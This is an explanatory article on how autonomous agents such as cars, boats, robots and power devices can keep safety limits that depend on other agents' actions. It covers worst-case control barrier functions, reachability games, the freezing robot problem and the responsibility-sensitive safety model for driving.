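# How an AI agent should act when its safety constraint depends on others' choices

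## Safety limits that one agent cannot keep alone

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out with little human direction, either on a computer or through a machine such as a car or a battery charger. Its designers give it a goal, such as reaching an address or filling a battery by morning, and usually some safety limits that it must not break while pursuing that goal. The agent can keep many of these limits by itself. Software that drives a car can keep it under 70 miles per hour whatever other traffic does, because the software controls the throttle and the brakes.

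Whether two cars collide depends on how both of them move. Similarly, a power line overheats under the total load of everything that draws from it, and a fishery runs out because of the whole fleet's catch, of which any one boat may land only a small part. A safety limit whose satisfaction depends on the actions of more than one agent is called a coupled constraint. Whether it holds depends on the joint action, meaning the combination of what all the agents do at one moment. An agent under such a limit has to allow for people and machines it does not control, often before it knows what they will do.

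### Private limits and coupled constraints

Drivers face both kinds of limit. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, part of Britain's official rulebook for road users, forbids drivers to exceed the road's speed limit and tells them to leave enough space to stop safely if the vehicle in front suddenly stops. The speed limit is private, but the gap is coupled because either driver can close it. Someone doing 65 mph on a motorway is within the speed limit but may still be far too close to the lorry ahead.

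Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on one another, has a compact way of writing this down. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) separates private constraints, which are functions of one player's strategy, from shared constraints, which are functions of everyone's. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, start from the set R of all joint actions that satisfy the constraint and work back to what each player may do. For two players, the actions open to player 1 are

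K₁(x₂) = { x₁ : (x₁, x₂) is in R }

K₁(x₂) is the set of all actions x₁ that satisfy the constraint when player 2 does x₂. Player 1's problem is feasible when this set has at least one member. The set is the same for every x₂ under a private limit, but changes with player 2's action under a coupled constraint.

Braouezec and Kiani (2021), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, describe a treaty that holds total greenhouse gas emissions below a threshold, so each country can emit only what the others leave. If the threshold is 100 and the others emit 85, the country has 15 left. If the others go up to 95, it has 5, though it has changed nothing itself. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) models two cars on one road in the same way, with the manoeuvres open to each car depending on the other's choice.

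Each agent may instead have its own limit. Braouezec and Kiani consider a country that has its own ceiling on pollution and receives some of that pollution from a neighbour. Its constraint is x₁ + b·x₂ ≤ r₁, where x₁ is the country's own contribution, b·x₂ the neighbour's, and r₁ the ceiling. A country can keep within its own ceiling and still push its neighbour over the neighbour's ceiling. For the two ceilings to work as one shared constraint, each country has to treat the other's ceiling as a restriction on itself, which Braouezec and Kiani say takes a binding agreement.

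### The ten-unit line

Take two agents, A and B, that draw power from a line with a limit of 10 units. Each wants 7. B's equipment lets it draw up to 8. Writing a and b for the two draws, the coupled constraint is

a + b ≤ 10

If A and B each draw the 7 units they want, the total is 14 and the line overloads. A can safely draw at most 10 − b units, where b is the amount B draws, so A can have its full 7 units when B draws 3 but only 2 when B draws 8.

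The formula gives the most A can draw once b is known, but the agents draw at the same time. A may pick 7 expecting B to take 3, while B picks 7 expecting the same of A. Boufous and colleagues acknowledge that players can end up with a combination that breaks the constraint. They list agreements, self-restriction and outside enforcement as the usual answers but, like most of the theory, don't take the problem further, though an agent connected to a real line has to deal with it.

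Replacing the limit with a penalty on A's use of the line would let A use the line more if the reward were high enough. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) object to this habit in machine learning. They argue that a constraint is a requirement, and that a solution that violates it is inadmissible however well it scores on everything else. A fixed penalty sets how much reward offsets each unit of use, but leaves the level of the limit out of the problem.

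Suppose A earns 1 point for each unit it draws and loses c points for each unit of total load on the line. A therefore gains 1 − c points from each unit it draws. It draws 7 units when c is 0.9, draws nothing when c is 1.1, and is indifferent between all amounts when c is exactly 1. No value of c makes A prefer 2 units when B draws 8 and 7 units when B draws 3, because A's gain from one more unit does not depend on B's draw. Penalizing only the load above 10 units works better, but A will still overload the line whenever that penalty is below 1 point per unit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt methods that penalize only violations from their criticism, and they do not object to penalties for soft preferences, such as a wish for a lower electricity bill.

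If B's equipment can instead draw up to 12 units, A can no longer guarantee the limit by any choice. If A draws 2 units, the total may reach 14, and if it draws nothing, the total may still reach 12. Doing nothing is unsafe on this line, though people tend to think of it as the safe option. When B draws 12, A's room is 10 − 12 = −2, so no draw is safe. A would have a safe action again if it had a battery that could feed 2 units back into the line, so what an agent can guarantee depends on its own physical abilities as well as on the others'.

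With any number of agents, one agent can keep the limit alone if the others' maximum draws add up to 10 or less, and it can safely draw whatever remains of the 10. If A shares the line with six small devices that can each draw 2 units, their maximums add up to 12. A again has no safe action, although none of the six could come close to overloading the line by itself.

### Who is able to keep the limit

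Two statements about the line sound alike and mean very different things:

- Some action of mine is safe for all of theirs: there is an a such that, for every b, a + b ≤ 10.
- Some joint action is safe: there is an a and there is a b such that a + b ≤ 10.

When B can draw up to 12, the claim about A's own action is false, but the claim about joint action is true, because A and B could each draw 5. The claims differ only in the words before b. "For every b" means that A's action must keep the limit whatever B draws, while "there is a b" means only that B could choose a draw that keeps it.

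Logicians have studied this distinction as a question of power. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, calls a group of players alpha-effective for a set of outcomes if it can guarantee an outcome in that set. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) uses ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ to mean that the group C has strategies that bring about φ no matter what the agents outside C do. When C includes every agent, the formula requires only that the agents have strategies that together bring about φ. On the line with B's maximum at 12, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩safe is false and ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩safe is true.

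The order of the words also matters, because "for every b there is an a" describes an agent that sees the other's choice before making its own. Seeing B's choice first doesn't help A guarantee the power line's limit, since drawing nothing is A's safest action whatever B does. It can help a great deal on the road. The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* describes two oncoming cars turning right at a crossroads, which can pass right side to right side or left side to left side. If both keep moving, each path is safe only when the other driver takes the matching one, so a driver who can see how the other car is positioned can pick the path that matches.

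The two statements about the line divide coupled constraints into three situations. In the easiest, the agent can keep the limit on its own. A can do this as long as B can draw no more than 8 units and A draws no more than 2.

In the next case, the agent can keep the limit only with others' help, as when B can draw 12 units. The agent may not need help from everyone. Suppose A shares the line with B and C, who can draw 6 units each. A cannot keep the limit alone, because B and C could draw 12 units between them, which is over the limit. But if A and B agree to draw no more than 4 units in total, the limit holds whatever C draws.

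Sometimes an agent can stay within its safety limit only if another agent acts. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents on a track and a formation rule that pushes them toward a spacing of 1.4. Agent 2 must stay within 0.5 of the centre, but it has no control input, so only the formation rule moves it. The agents start at −0.3 and 0.3, closer together than the rule's spacing, and without intervention the rule would push agent 2 past its boundary. Agent 1 can prevent this by moving quickly in the opposite direction, so that it reaches −0.9 or beyond, and the full spacing is open, before agent 2 gets to 0.5.

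In the worst case, no joint action meets every safety limit. Suppose A and B both run equipment that fails below 6 units. Together they need 12, but the power line can carry only 10. In *Equilibrium and Infeasibility*, Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026) analyse a version in which two players share a resource of size 1 and each requires some minimum. When the minimums are too large, no division satisfies both players. For such games they propose a solution in which, under certain conditions, each player considers only the actions that violate her own requirements least and takes the most useful of those. That is a reasonable way to choose between bad outcomes, but some limit is still broken. On the power line, either equipment would fail or the line would be overloaded.

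An agent can move between being able to keep a limit alone and depending on others to keep it, sometimes within seconds. A circuit breaker that cuts B off at 8 units lets A keep the limit alone again. A driver who stays far enough behind a lorry can avoid hitting it whatever it does, but two metres behind it at 60 miles per hour, the same driver depends on the lorry not braking. An agent can also be mistaken about which situation it is in. If A believes that B can draw at most 8 units when B can draw 12, A will confidently draw 2 units, and the line may overload.

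### Four dispositions

When a coupled constraint binds, the agents cannot all do what they want within the limit. For these cases, an agent needs a settled way of acting, which we call its disposition.

An agent that follows worst-case play chooses only actions that keep the limit whatever the others are physically able to do. Because B can draw up to 8 units, A draws only 2 and gives up the other 5 it wanted. The equivalent for drivers is The Highway Code's rule never to get closer to the vehicle in front than the overall stopping distance.

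Reliance means acting on a stated assumption that the others will do their part. If A assumes that both agents will keep to an equal share, it draws 5. If B then takes 8, the total reaches 13. A driver who crosses a junction on green relies on the drivers facing red to stop.

In negotiation, the agents agree on how much of the burden each will carry, using messages, bids or a shared procedure. A might end up with 6 units and B with 4, though under many other splits, too, neither agent could gain by changing only its own choice while staying within the limit. Drivers negotiate without speaking when two slow queues merge by taking turns.

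Deferring means letting a priority rule, another agent, a coordinator or a person decide. When A defers to B, it waits to see what B draws and takes what remains, which is 3 units if B draws 7. A driver at a give-way sign similarly waits for a gap in the traffic on the main road.

The table below shows the total load for each disposition while B's maximum is 8. In the negotiation row, B has agreed to draw 4 and may or may not do so.

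| A's disposition | A draws | Total if B draws 4 | Total if B draws 7 | Total if B draws 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case play | 2 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Reliance on an equal share | 5 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Negotiation (6 and 4) | 6 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Deferring | 6, 3 or 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Deferring does best in the table because it fills the line without ever overloading it, but the table leaves out time. A draws nothing while it waits, and the totals hold only if B's draw stays the same afterwards. If B is drawing 4 when A checks, and increases its draw to 8 after A starts drawing 6, the load is 14.

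An agent can also rely on some partners or signals more than others. The Highway Code lets drivers go on a green light if there is room to clear the junction, but it tells a driver waiting at a junction not to assume that a car signalling left will turn. The law requires other drivers to stop at a red light, whereas an indicator may be on only because someone forgot to cancel it.

If B's maximum is 12, A has no action that is safe in the worst case, and waiting for B to go first does not free capacity on the line. The limit then holds only if B stays below its maximum. A needs good reason to expect this, an agreement that B will honour, or a coordinator with the power to restrain B.

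## Planning for the worst the others could do

On the power line, worst-case play takes one subtraction: B can draw at most 8 units, so A draws 2. It is harder for agents that move. A car can be well clear of an obstacle and still be going too fast to stop before it gets there, so a moving agent has to stay out of situations that it could not escape later. Engineers do this in three steps:

1. Bound what the others can physically do, such as their top speed, acceleration and sharpest turn.
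2. Compute the safe set. A state is the list of numbers that describes a situation at one moment, usually positions and speeds, and the safe set contains every state from which the agent can keep the limit against anything within the bound.
3. Permit only actions that keep the state inside the safe set.

The agent doesn't need to receive messages from the others or guess their intentions. The restrictions limit its actions only near the edge of the safe set.

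### Two boats on a line

Suppose two boats, A and B, are heading straight for each other at 1 metre per second each. They must stay at least 15 metres apart, and neither can go faster than 2 metres per second in either direction. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses this safety distance and these speeds for small uncrewed boats. Suppose also that each boat can change its speed by 0.5 metres per second every second and that neither has room to turn.

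A's best defence is full reverse. A needs 4 seconds to go from 1 metre per second forwards to 1 metre per second backwards. If B holds its speed, the gap then stops shrinking. The closing speed falls steadily from 2 metres per second to 0 during those 4 seconds, so the gap shrinks by 4 metres. A must start reversing when the boats are 19 metres apart.

If B may accelerate, the worst it can do is start accelerating to full speed immediately. For the first 2 seconds, B gains speed as fast as A loses it, so the gap keeps closing at 2 metres per second, shrinking by 4 metres. A then needs another 4 seconds to reach 2 metres per second in reverse, during which the gap shrinks by another 4 metres.

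| What B does | Distance lost | Separation A needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses as hard as A | 2 m | 17 m |
| Holds its speed | 4 m | 19 m |
| Accelerates towards A | 8 m | 23 m |

If A plans for the worst B could do, it has to react 4 metres earlier than if it knew B would hold its speed. If B's top speed were 2.5 metres per second, no separation would be enough, because B would keep gaining half a metre every second even with A at full reverse.

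### The reachability game

The case of two boats on a line can be solved by hand. When vehicles can turn, engineers treat the encounter as a game, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains. One player chooses the agent's actions to keep the safety margin as large as possible, and the opponent chooses everyone else's to make it as small as possible.

Let ℓ(x) be the margin in state x, which for the boats is their separation minus 15 metres. Let V(x, k) be the smallest margin that will occur between time step k and the end of the planning period if both players play perfectly. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, compute it with this rule:

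V(x, k) = min { ℓ(x), max over a of min over b of V(x′, k + 1) }

Here a is the agent's action, b is the others' action, and x′ is the resulting state. The smallest margin from now on is the lesser of the present margin and the smallest one still to come. At the last step V equals ℓ, so the computation starts there and works backwards. The safe set consists of the states where V is not negative. For boats approaching at 1 metre per second each, V is 2 metres when they are 25 metres apart and 0 when they are 23 metres apart, given a long enough planning period.

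The order of "max" and "min" lets the opponent choose b after seeing a. Bansal and colleagues give the opponent this advantage deliberately, so that the result holds in the worst case. In continuous time the rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

∂V/∂t + max over a of min over b of ∇V · f(x, a, b) = 0

The function f gives the rate at which each state variable changes, and ∇V gives the effect of each variable on V. Their product is the rate at which the motion changes the margin. In this form the equation gives the margin at the end of the period. To cover the whole period, the computation also caps V at the present margin.

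Solving the equation also yields a controller. The agent can pursue its goal while V is well above zero, and when V gets close to zero it switches to the action a that achieves the maximum.

This takes a lot of computation, because standard methods store a value of V for every point on a grid of states, and each extra state variable multiplies the number of points. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) includes a pursuit game between two vehicles in a plane. The game has four state variables, two for relative position and two for relative velocity. With 15 grid points per variable, the grid has about 51,000 points, and with 35 it has 1.5 million. A third vehicle would add four more variables and bring the finer grid to more than 2 trillion points. Bansal and colleagues report that researchers could not solve collision avoidance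 among three vehicles until they solved the game for pairs and added logic to combine the answers.

Feng and colleagues replace the grid with a neural network and solve problems with up to 80 state variables. Their method also kept a small physical race car from colliding. But a network only approximates V, so its estimate may mark a state as safe when the agent can no longer escape. During training, they penalize this error more than the opposite error, which should make it rarer but does not rule it out.

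### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives the agent a test that it can apply from moment to moment, with less computation than solving the whole game. This function, h, depends on the state and is positive when the agent is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The agent has to choose actions that keep h at or above zero.

Forbidding h to fall at all would work, but then the boats could never approach each other. The usual condition lets h fall, and slows the permitted fall as h gets smaller:

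dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The positive constant α sets how quickly the agent may use up its margin. Suppose h starts at 100 and α is 1 per second. If h falls as fast as the condition allows, it follows the curve 100·e^(−t), dropping to about 37 after one second and 14 after two but never reaching zero. Every other permitted path stays on or above that curve. In general, h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so an agent that starts safe remains safe.

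To get from this condition to a restriction on actions, write out the rate of change. For a single agent with control u, such as a throttle setting, it is ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u), where f is the motion that would happen anyway and g is the effect of the control. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out the standard safety filter. The agent's ordinary software proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies

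∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h

If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. The condition is linear in u, so finding the nearest permitted action is a small, standard optimization problem.

With two agents, h depends on the states of both, and its rate of change includes an effect from each agent's control. A does not know what B will do. Paine and colleagues therefore replace B's contribution with the lowest value it could take, which they call ζ:

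ζ = min over u_B of ∇_B h · g(x_B)u_B

∇_A h · g(x_A)u_A + ζ ≥ −α·h

The minimum covers every control B can physically apply. When B can move towards A, ζ is negative, so A's own action must make up for it.

For the boats, Paine and colleagues use h = d² − 15², where d is the separation in metres, and set α to 1. If the boats approach head-on at speeds v_A and v_B, then dh/dt is −2d(v_A + v_B), and the condition becomes

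2d(v_A + v_B) ≤ d² − 225

At 18 metres the right-hand side is 99, so the two speeds may total at most 99/36, or 2.75 metres per second. In the worst case B moves at 2 metres per second, which leaves A at most 0.75.

| Separation | A's highest forward speed if B holds 1 m/s | A's highest forward speed if B may do 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2 m/s (full speed) | 2 m/s (full speed) |
| 18 m | 1.75 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
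| 16 m | must reverse at 0.03 m/s | must reverse at 1.03 m/s |
| 15 m | must reverse at 1 m/s | must reverse at 2 m/s |

Paine and colleagues' filter also controls the rudder, so a real boat can often turn away when this simplified one would have to reverse. The filter applies one such condition for each neighbour.

These separations are smaller than those in the earlier table because this model lets a boat change speed instantly. Paine and colleagues chose this model because one boat usually does not know how another's engine and hull respond. When the control sets acceleration, a distance-based h no longer works directly, because the control does not appear in its rate of change. The value V from the reachability game already accounts for momentum. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the two methods.

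### What the guarantee covers

Both methods prove that the limit holds if the agent starts in the safe set, the others stay within the assumed bound, the model of how everything moves is right, and the agent always has a permitted action available. A reachability computation covers its planning period, while a barrier function's guarantee applies indefinitely. Paine and colleagues also assume that each boat has its neighbours' positions and can move at least as fast as they can.

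The guarantee keeps the agent safe but does not ensure that it reaches its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filter can make a system stop at points its designers did not intend or circle endlessly.

An error in the model can use up the margin quickly. At 19.6 metres, the filter lets both boats approach at their full 2 metres per second. If A can actually change its speed by only 0.5 metres per second every second, and B keeps coming, the boats will close another 16 metres before A is reversing fast enough to stop the gap shrinking, which leaves them 3.6 metres apart instead of 15.

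Small errors in the bound need not be disastrous. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. This supports the common practice of setting the limit short of actual harm. That margin helps little when the bound is badly wrong, as when A far underestimates B's maximum on the power line.

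Sometimes no action passes the test. For example, A might be between two boats, B and C, 15 metres from each, when both can approach at 2 metres per second. A could keep clear of either boat if the other weren't there, but now it must move away from both at 2 metres per second. This is impossible because they are on opposite sides, and going sideways satisfies neither condition.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related conflict between safety conditions and the limits of an agent's own motors or engines. For systems with linear dynamics, it gives tests that certify in advance where the filter will always have a solution. Paine and colleagues' filter handles the conflict when it arises. It loosens only the conditions it cannot meet, by as little as possible, and steers the boat hard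 back towards safety, but as a best effort without a guarantee.

### What caution costs

Paine and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the worst-case filter in simulations in which boats crossed a circle 64 metres wide from different sides at the same time. They compared the filter with software that follows COLREGS, the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, and ran 100,000 encounters for each arrangement. They counted boats coming within 10 metres of each other as a near miss and within 3 metres as a collision. The last two columns compare each crossing with one on empty water.

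| Method | Near misses | Collisions | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rules only | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Worst-case filter only | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

The filter prevented the collisions, but boats using it alone travelled much further. Adding the collision rules removed most of the extra distance, partly because boats following the rules slowed down and waited for encounters to pass. The 174 near misses are harder for the theory to explain, since the filter was supposed to keep the boats 15 metres apart. Drift, limited turning at low speed and encounters with several boats at once are all plausible causes. The boats still avoided collisions because the 15-metre limit was generous.

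The researchers also tried the filter on the water with three uncrewed boats and one driven by a person, who deliberately held a straight course instead of always following the rules. The uncrewed boats avoided the driven boat and each other. In one round with the filter alone, the largest uncrewed boat made several sharp turns before it got past.

Many settings lack the room for detours that open water provides. On the power line, A draws less power than it could even on days when B draws almost nothing, and on a larger grid cautious devices can all fail together. When robots work among people, caution can bring the work to a halt.

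### The freezing robot problem

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) studied the freezing robot problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complicated enough, its planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though there is usually a way through.

This happens easily. Someone who can walk at 1.3 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 48 square metres three seconds from now. Trautman tested a robot in a 20-square-metre area of a university cafeteria, so the places one diner could reach in three seconds are enough to cover all of it.

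Strict worst-case play is therefore hopeless in a cafeteria, so planners for crowds work with where people will probably go. Trautman argues that even perfect predictions would not stop a robot from freezing. Suppose the robot knows the exact path each person will take. It adds up the length of each path it could take and a penalty for every collision, then chooses the path with the lowest total. Each additional person adds another path to avoid, so the lowest available total can stay the same or rise but cannot fall. As more people enter a room of fixed size, their paths eventually leave no gap. Uncertainty about those paths only enlarges the area the robot has to avoid, so imperfect predictions cannot do better.

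People get through crowds by making room for one another. If several people are walking towards a robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that treats their paths as fixed has to route the robot all the way round them, even though they would have parted to let it through.

In Trautman's argument, "perfect prediction" means knowing exactly where people will go, but the robot's planner treats those paths as fixed whatever the robot does. A forecast of how people would respond to each of the robot's possible moves would include the gap they would open for it. The argument therefore counts against treating people as moving obstacles, but does not rule out predicting how they would respond to the robot. It also applies only to dense crowds, since in a sparse one accurate predictions of fixed paths may be all the robot needs.

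Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, with 488 runs in the cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 metres through whoever was there. An operator stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted those runs as unsafe.

One planner predicted people's movements without accounting for how they would respond to the robot. It was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. The share of unsafe runs passed 50% at a density of 0.3 people per square metre, or six people in the test area, and 80% at 0.55. The robot tended to creep along the walls looking for space nobody would use, and its movements were not precise enough to do this safely.

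A simpler planner, closer to worst-case play, headed straight for the goal at the fastest speed that kept a collision sufficiently unlikely. It was safe in every run, but its travel times rose steeply with crowd density. Above 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin.

Crowds reduce a robot's performance well before they bring it to a stop. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, cite a threefold drop at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. They think the underlying error is that robots misjudge how willing people are to share space, which can happen with only one person present. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a doorway wide enough for both. The robot's planner predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight through the middle, so the robot moves aside, even though the pedestrian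 would probably have made room.

### Getting the robot moving again

Some researchers keep the worst-case approach but tighten the bound. In *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) measure danger by how soon another aircraft could hit the agent if it tried, given its limits on speed and acceleration. An aircraft that is close by but flying away fast must first slow down and turn, so it restricts the agent less than it would under a distance rule.

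In simulations, the new barrier allowed up to twice as much progress as a distance-based one with half the collision rate, though some collisions still occurred. The measure assumes that the threatened aircraft keeps flying straight while the other chases it. It therefore gives the time available to react but, unlike a full reachability game, doesn't determine whether reacting will work.

A bound can also come from data. Bansal and colleagues describe a system that starts with cautious assumptions and revises its safe set as it gathers evidence. It overrides the robot's learning software only when the computed guarantee requires it or new observations cast doubt on that guarantee. A small drone learned to fly under this system without crashing, and it backed away when the researchers introduced a strong disturbance.

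Learned bounds are riskier when they describe other agents, who can change their behaviour. If B has drawn no more than 5 units all month, A might take 5 as the bound and draw 5 itself. But B's equipment can still draw 8, and if it does, the line will overload. A is therefore relying on B's habits, even if the software still labels the bound as the worst case. Responsibility-sensitive safety, a model for self-driving cars, involves a similar reliance but makes it explicit, since cars plan for what other drivers can reasonably be expected to do.

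A robot can also avoid places where it is likely to get stuck. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) predict which pedestrians are about to box the robot in, draw a zone around their future positions, and turn the robot by the smallest angle needed to avoid it. The method does not assume that people will cooperate, and they report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods in challenging scenarios. It is designed for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and they accept that beyond some density it is hard to avoid freezing entirely without people's help.

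In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) trained a navigation policy by trial and error, so that the robot learns to coordinate with the people around it without an explicit model of how they respond.

Trautman's remedy is to model how people make room for the robot. The planner starts with separate predictions of each person's path and the robot's, then multiplies them by a term that makes any combination of paths unlikely if two come too close. It picks the most probable combination and sends the robot along its part. In the cafeteria, the fullest version of this planner was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs, against 63% for the planner built on the assumption that people would not respond to the robot. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, both failed consistently.

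People also had to notice the robot to make room for it. The first version was a low machine with a camera and a laptop on top. Diners hardly saw it in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, so the researchers built it up to roughly the shape of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

Trautman warns against the other extreme of assuming that everyone will give way, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, the robot starts by expecting a person to make some room. If the person keeps coming, the observations gradually outweigh that expectation, and the robot goes around them.

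## Relying on others to do their part

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has others ahead, behind and on both sides. If they all close in at once, nothing the driver does will prevent a collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car could rule this out only by staying in the car park, which is the freezing robot problem on a larger scale. People use motorways anyway because they expect other drivers to stay in lane and keep their distance.

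An agent that relies on others has to state its expectations of them precisely enough to use in calculations. Engineers do this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent guarantees certain behavior, assuming the others stay within stated bounds.

### When mutual promises hold

Suppose A and B each promise the other to draw no more than 5 units from the ten-unit line, provided that the other also draws no more than 5. If both then draw 7, the line overloads, yet neither has broken its promise, because the promises are circular and each applied only if the other agent stayed within 5.

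Dropping one of the conditions solves this. If B promises to stay within 5 whatever A does, A's condition is met and A has to stay within 5 too.

Two conditional promises can also work if each depends only on what the other agent has already done. For example, two agents might both start at 5 units or less, and each might promise to stay there for the next minute as long as the other has never exceeded 5. Before the first minute in which either agent exceeded 5, both would have stayed within the limit, so both promises would still apply and whoever exceeded 5 would break one. If both keep their promises, neither ever exceeds 5.

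The bound that A assumes must also match the one that B has promised. If A assumes that B will stay within 5 units, but B has promised only to stay within 6, both can keep their promises and still put a total of 11 units on the line. A promise is also useless if the agent making it cannot keep it, for example because its equipment fails below 6 units.

These promises give no useful guidance after a breach. Once B has exceeded 5, A is free to draw 7 itself, which makes the overload worse. A workable scheme also has to specify an agent's obligations when another agent has failed to do its part.

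### Responsibility-sensitive safety

The best-known scheme of this kind for self-driving cars is responsibility-sensitive safety, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It turns the legal duty of care, the duty to take reasonable care when your actions could harm others, into mathematics. It starts from five rules:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
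2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, even when it is yours.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains how the rules become an assume-guarantee scheme. Each driving situation has a condition that the car can check immediately, such as a minimum gap, and a proper response that the car must carry out when the condition is about to fail. Designers must prove that the proper response prevents a collision if other road users behave responsibly, and that the response is itself responsible, so that other road users can rely on it in turn.

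### The safe following distance

For one car following another, the condition is a minimum gap:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_front)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at b_own or harder, and relies on the front car braking no harder than b_front. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

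Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 31 metres during the response time, reaching 32 m/s, and another 128 metres while braking, for a total of 159 metres. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 75 metres, so the rear car needs a gap of 159 − 75 = 84 metres.

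The last column of the table gives the traffic that one lane can carry if every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Front car's stopping distance | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 75 m | 84 m | 1,210 |
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | 103 m | 1,000 |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 114 m | 910 |
| It could stop instantly | 0 m | 159 m | 660 |

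The bottom row assumes the worst case, in which the front car stops instantly and the rear car needs its whole stopping distance of 159 metres. Relying on the front car to brake no harder than 6 m/s² lets the lane carry over 80% more traffic than in that case.

The response time matters about as much. Hasuo quotes an example with a response time of 0.3 seconds, front braking of 8 m/s² and otherwise the same values as here. At 30 m/s, the gap falls from 103 metres to 70.

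Suppose the rear car keeps 84 metres and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6. If the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it will hit the stationary front car at about 12 m/s. But if it holds its speed while responding and then brakes at 4.1 m/s², it will just stop in time. The formula's pessimistic assumptions about the rear car's driving partly offset its optimistic assumption about the front car's braking.

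### The proper response and the proof

A situation is dangerous when the gap is below the minimum. From that moment, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* for the response time, and must then brake at *b_own* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must not set off.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions starts with the rear car setting off at a safe gap. Before the cars can touch, the gap has to become unsafe, and when it first does so it equals the minimum. The formula already allows for the rear car's worst permitted driving and the front car's hardest assumed braking, so the rear car will either regain a safe gap or stop without a collision. If it stops, it stays put until the gap is safe. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies, so the rear car never hits the car in front.

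The formula can compare only the two stopping points because it assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear car. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped.

The front car also has a duty not to brake harder than b_front. This duty does not depend on what the rear car does, so the duties are not circular. They also never conflict. In a queue where b_own is 4 and b_front is 8, each car must brake at 4 or more for the car ahead and at 8 or less for the car behind, and it can do both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that adding a duty to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind could create a conflict, because a car might have to accelerate and brake at once. Without that duty, a car can check each neighbour separately and obey the strictest result.

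Cars moving side by side also need a safe sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only when both the sideways and lengthwise distances are too small. Under the model, the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. In a reckless cut-in, a car drifts towards one already beside it, so the sideways distance became unsafe last and the drifting car has to stop drifting. In tailgating, a car comes up behind another in the same lane, so the lengthwise distance became unsafe last and the car behind has to brake.

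Two cars meeting head-on both have to brake. At 30 m/s each, with the values above, they need 318 metres between them. Under the model, the car on the wrong side of the road should brake harder.

At junctions, one route has priority, but a car on that route must still brake for someone stuck in its way if it has enough distance.

### From "no collision" to "I do not cause one"

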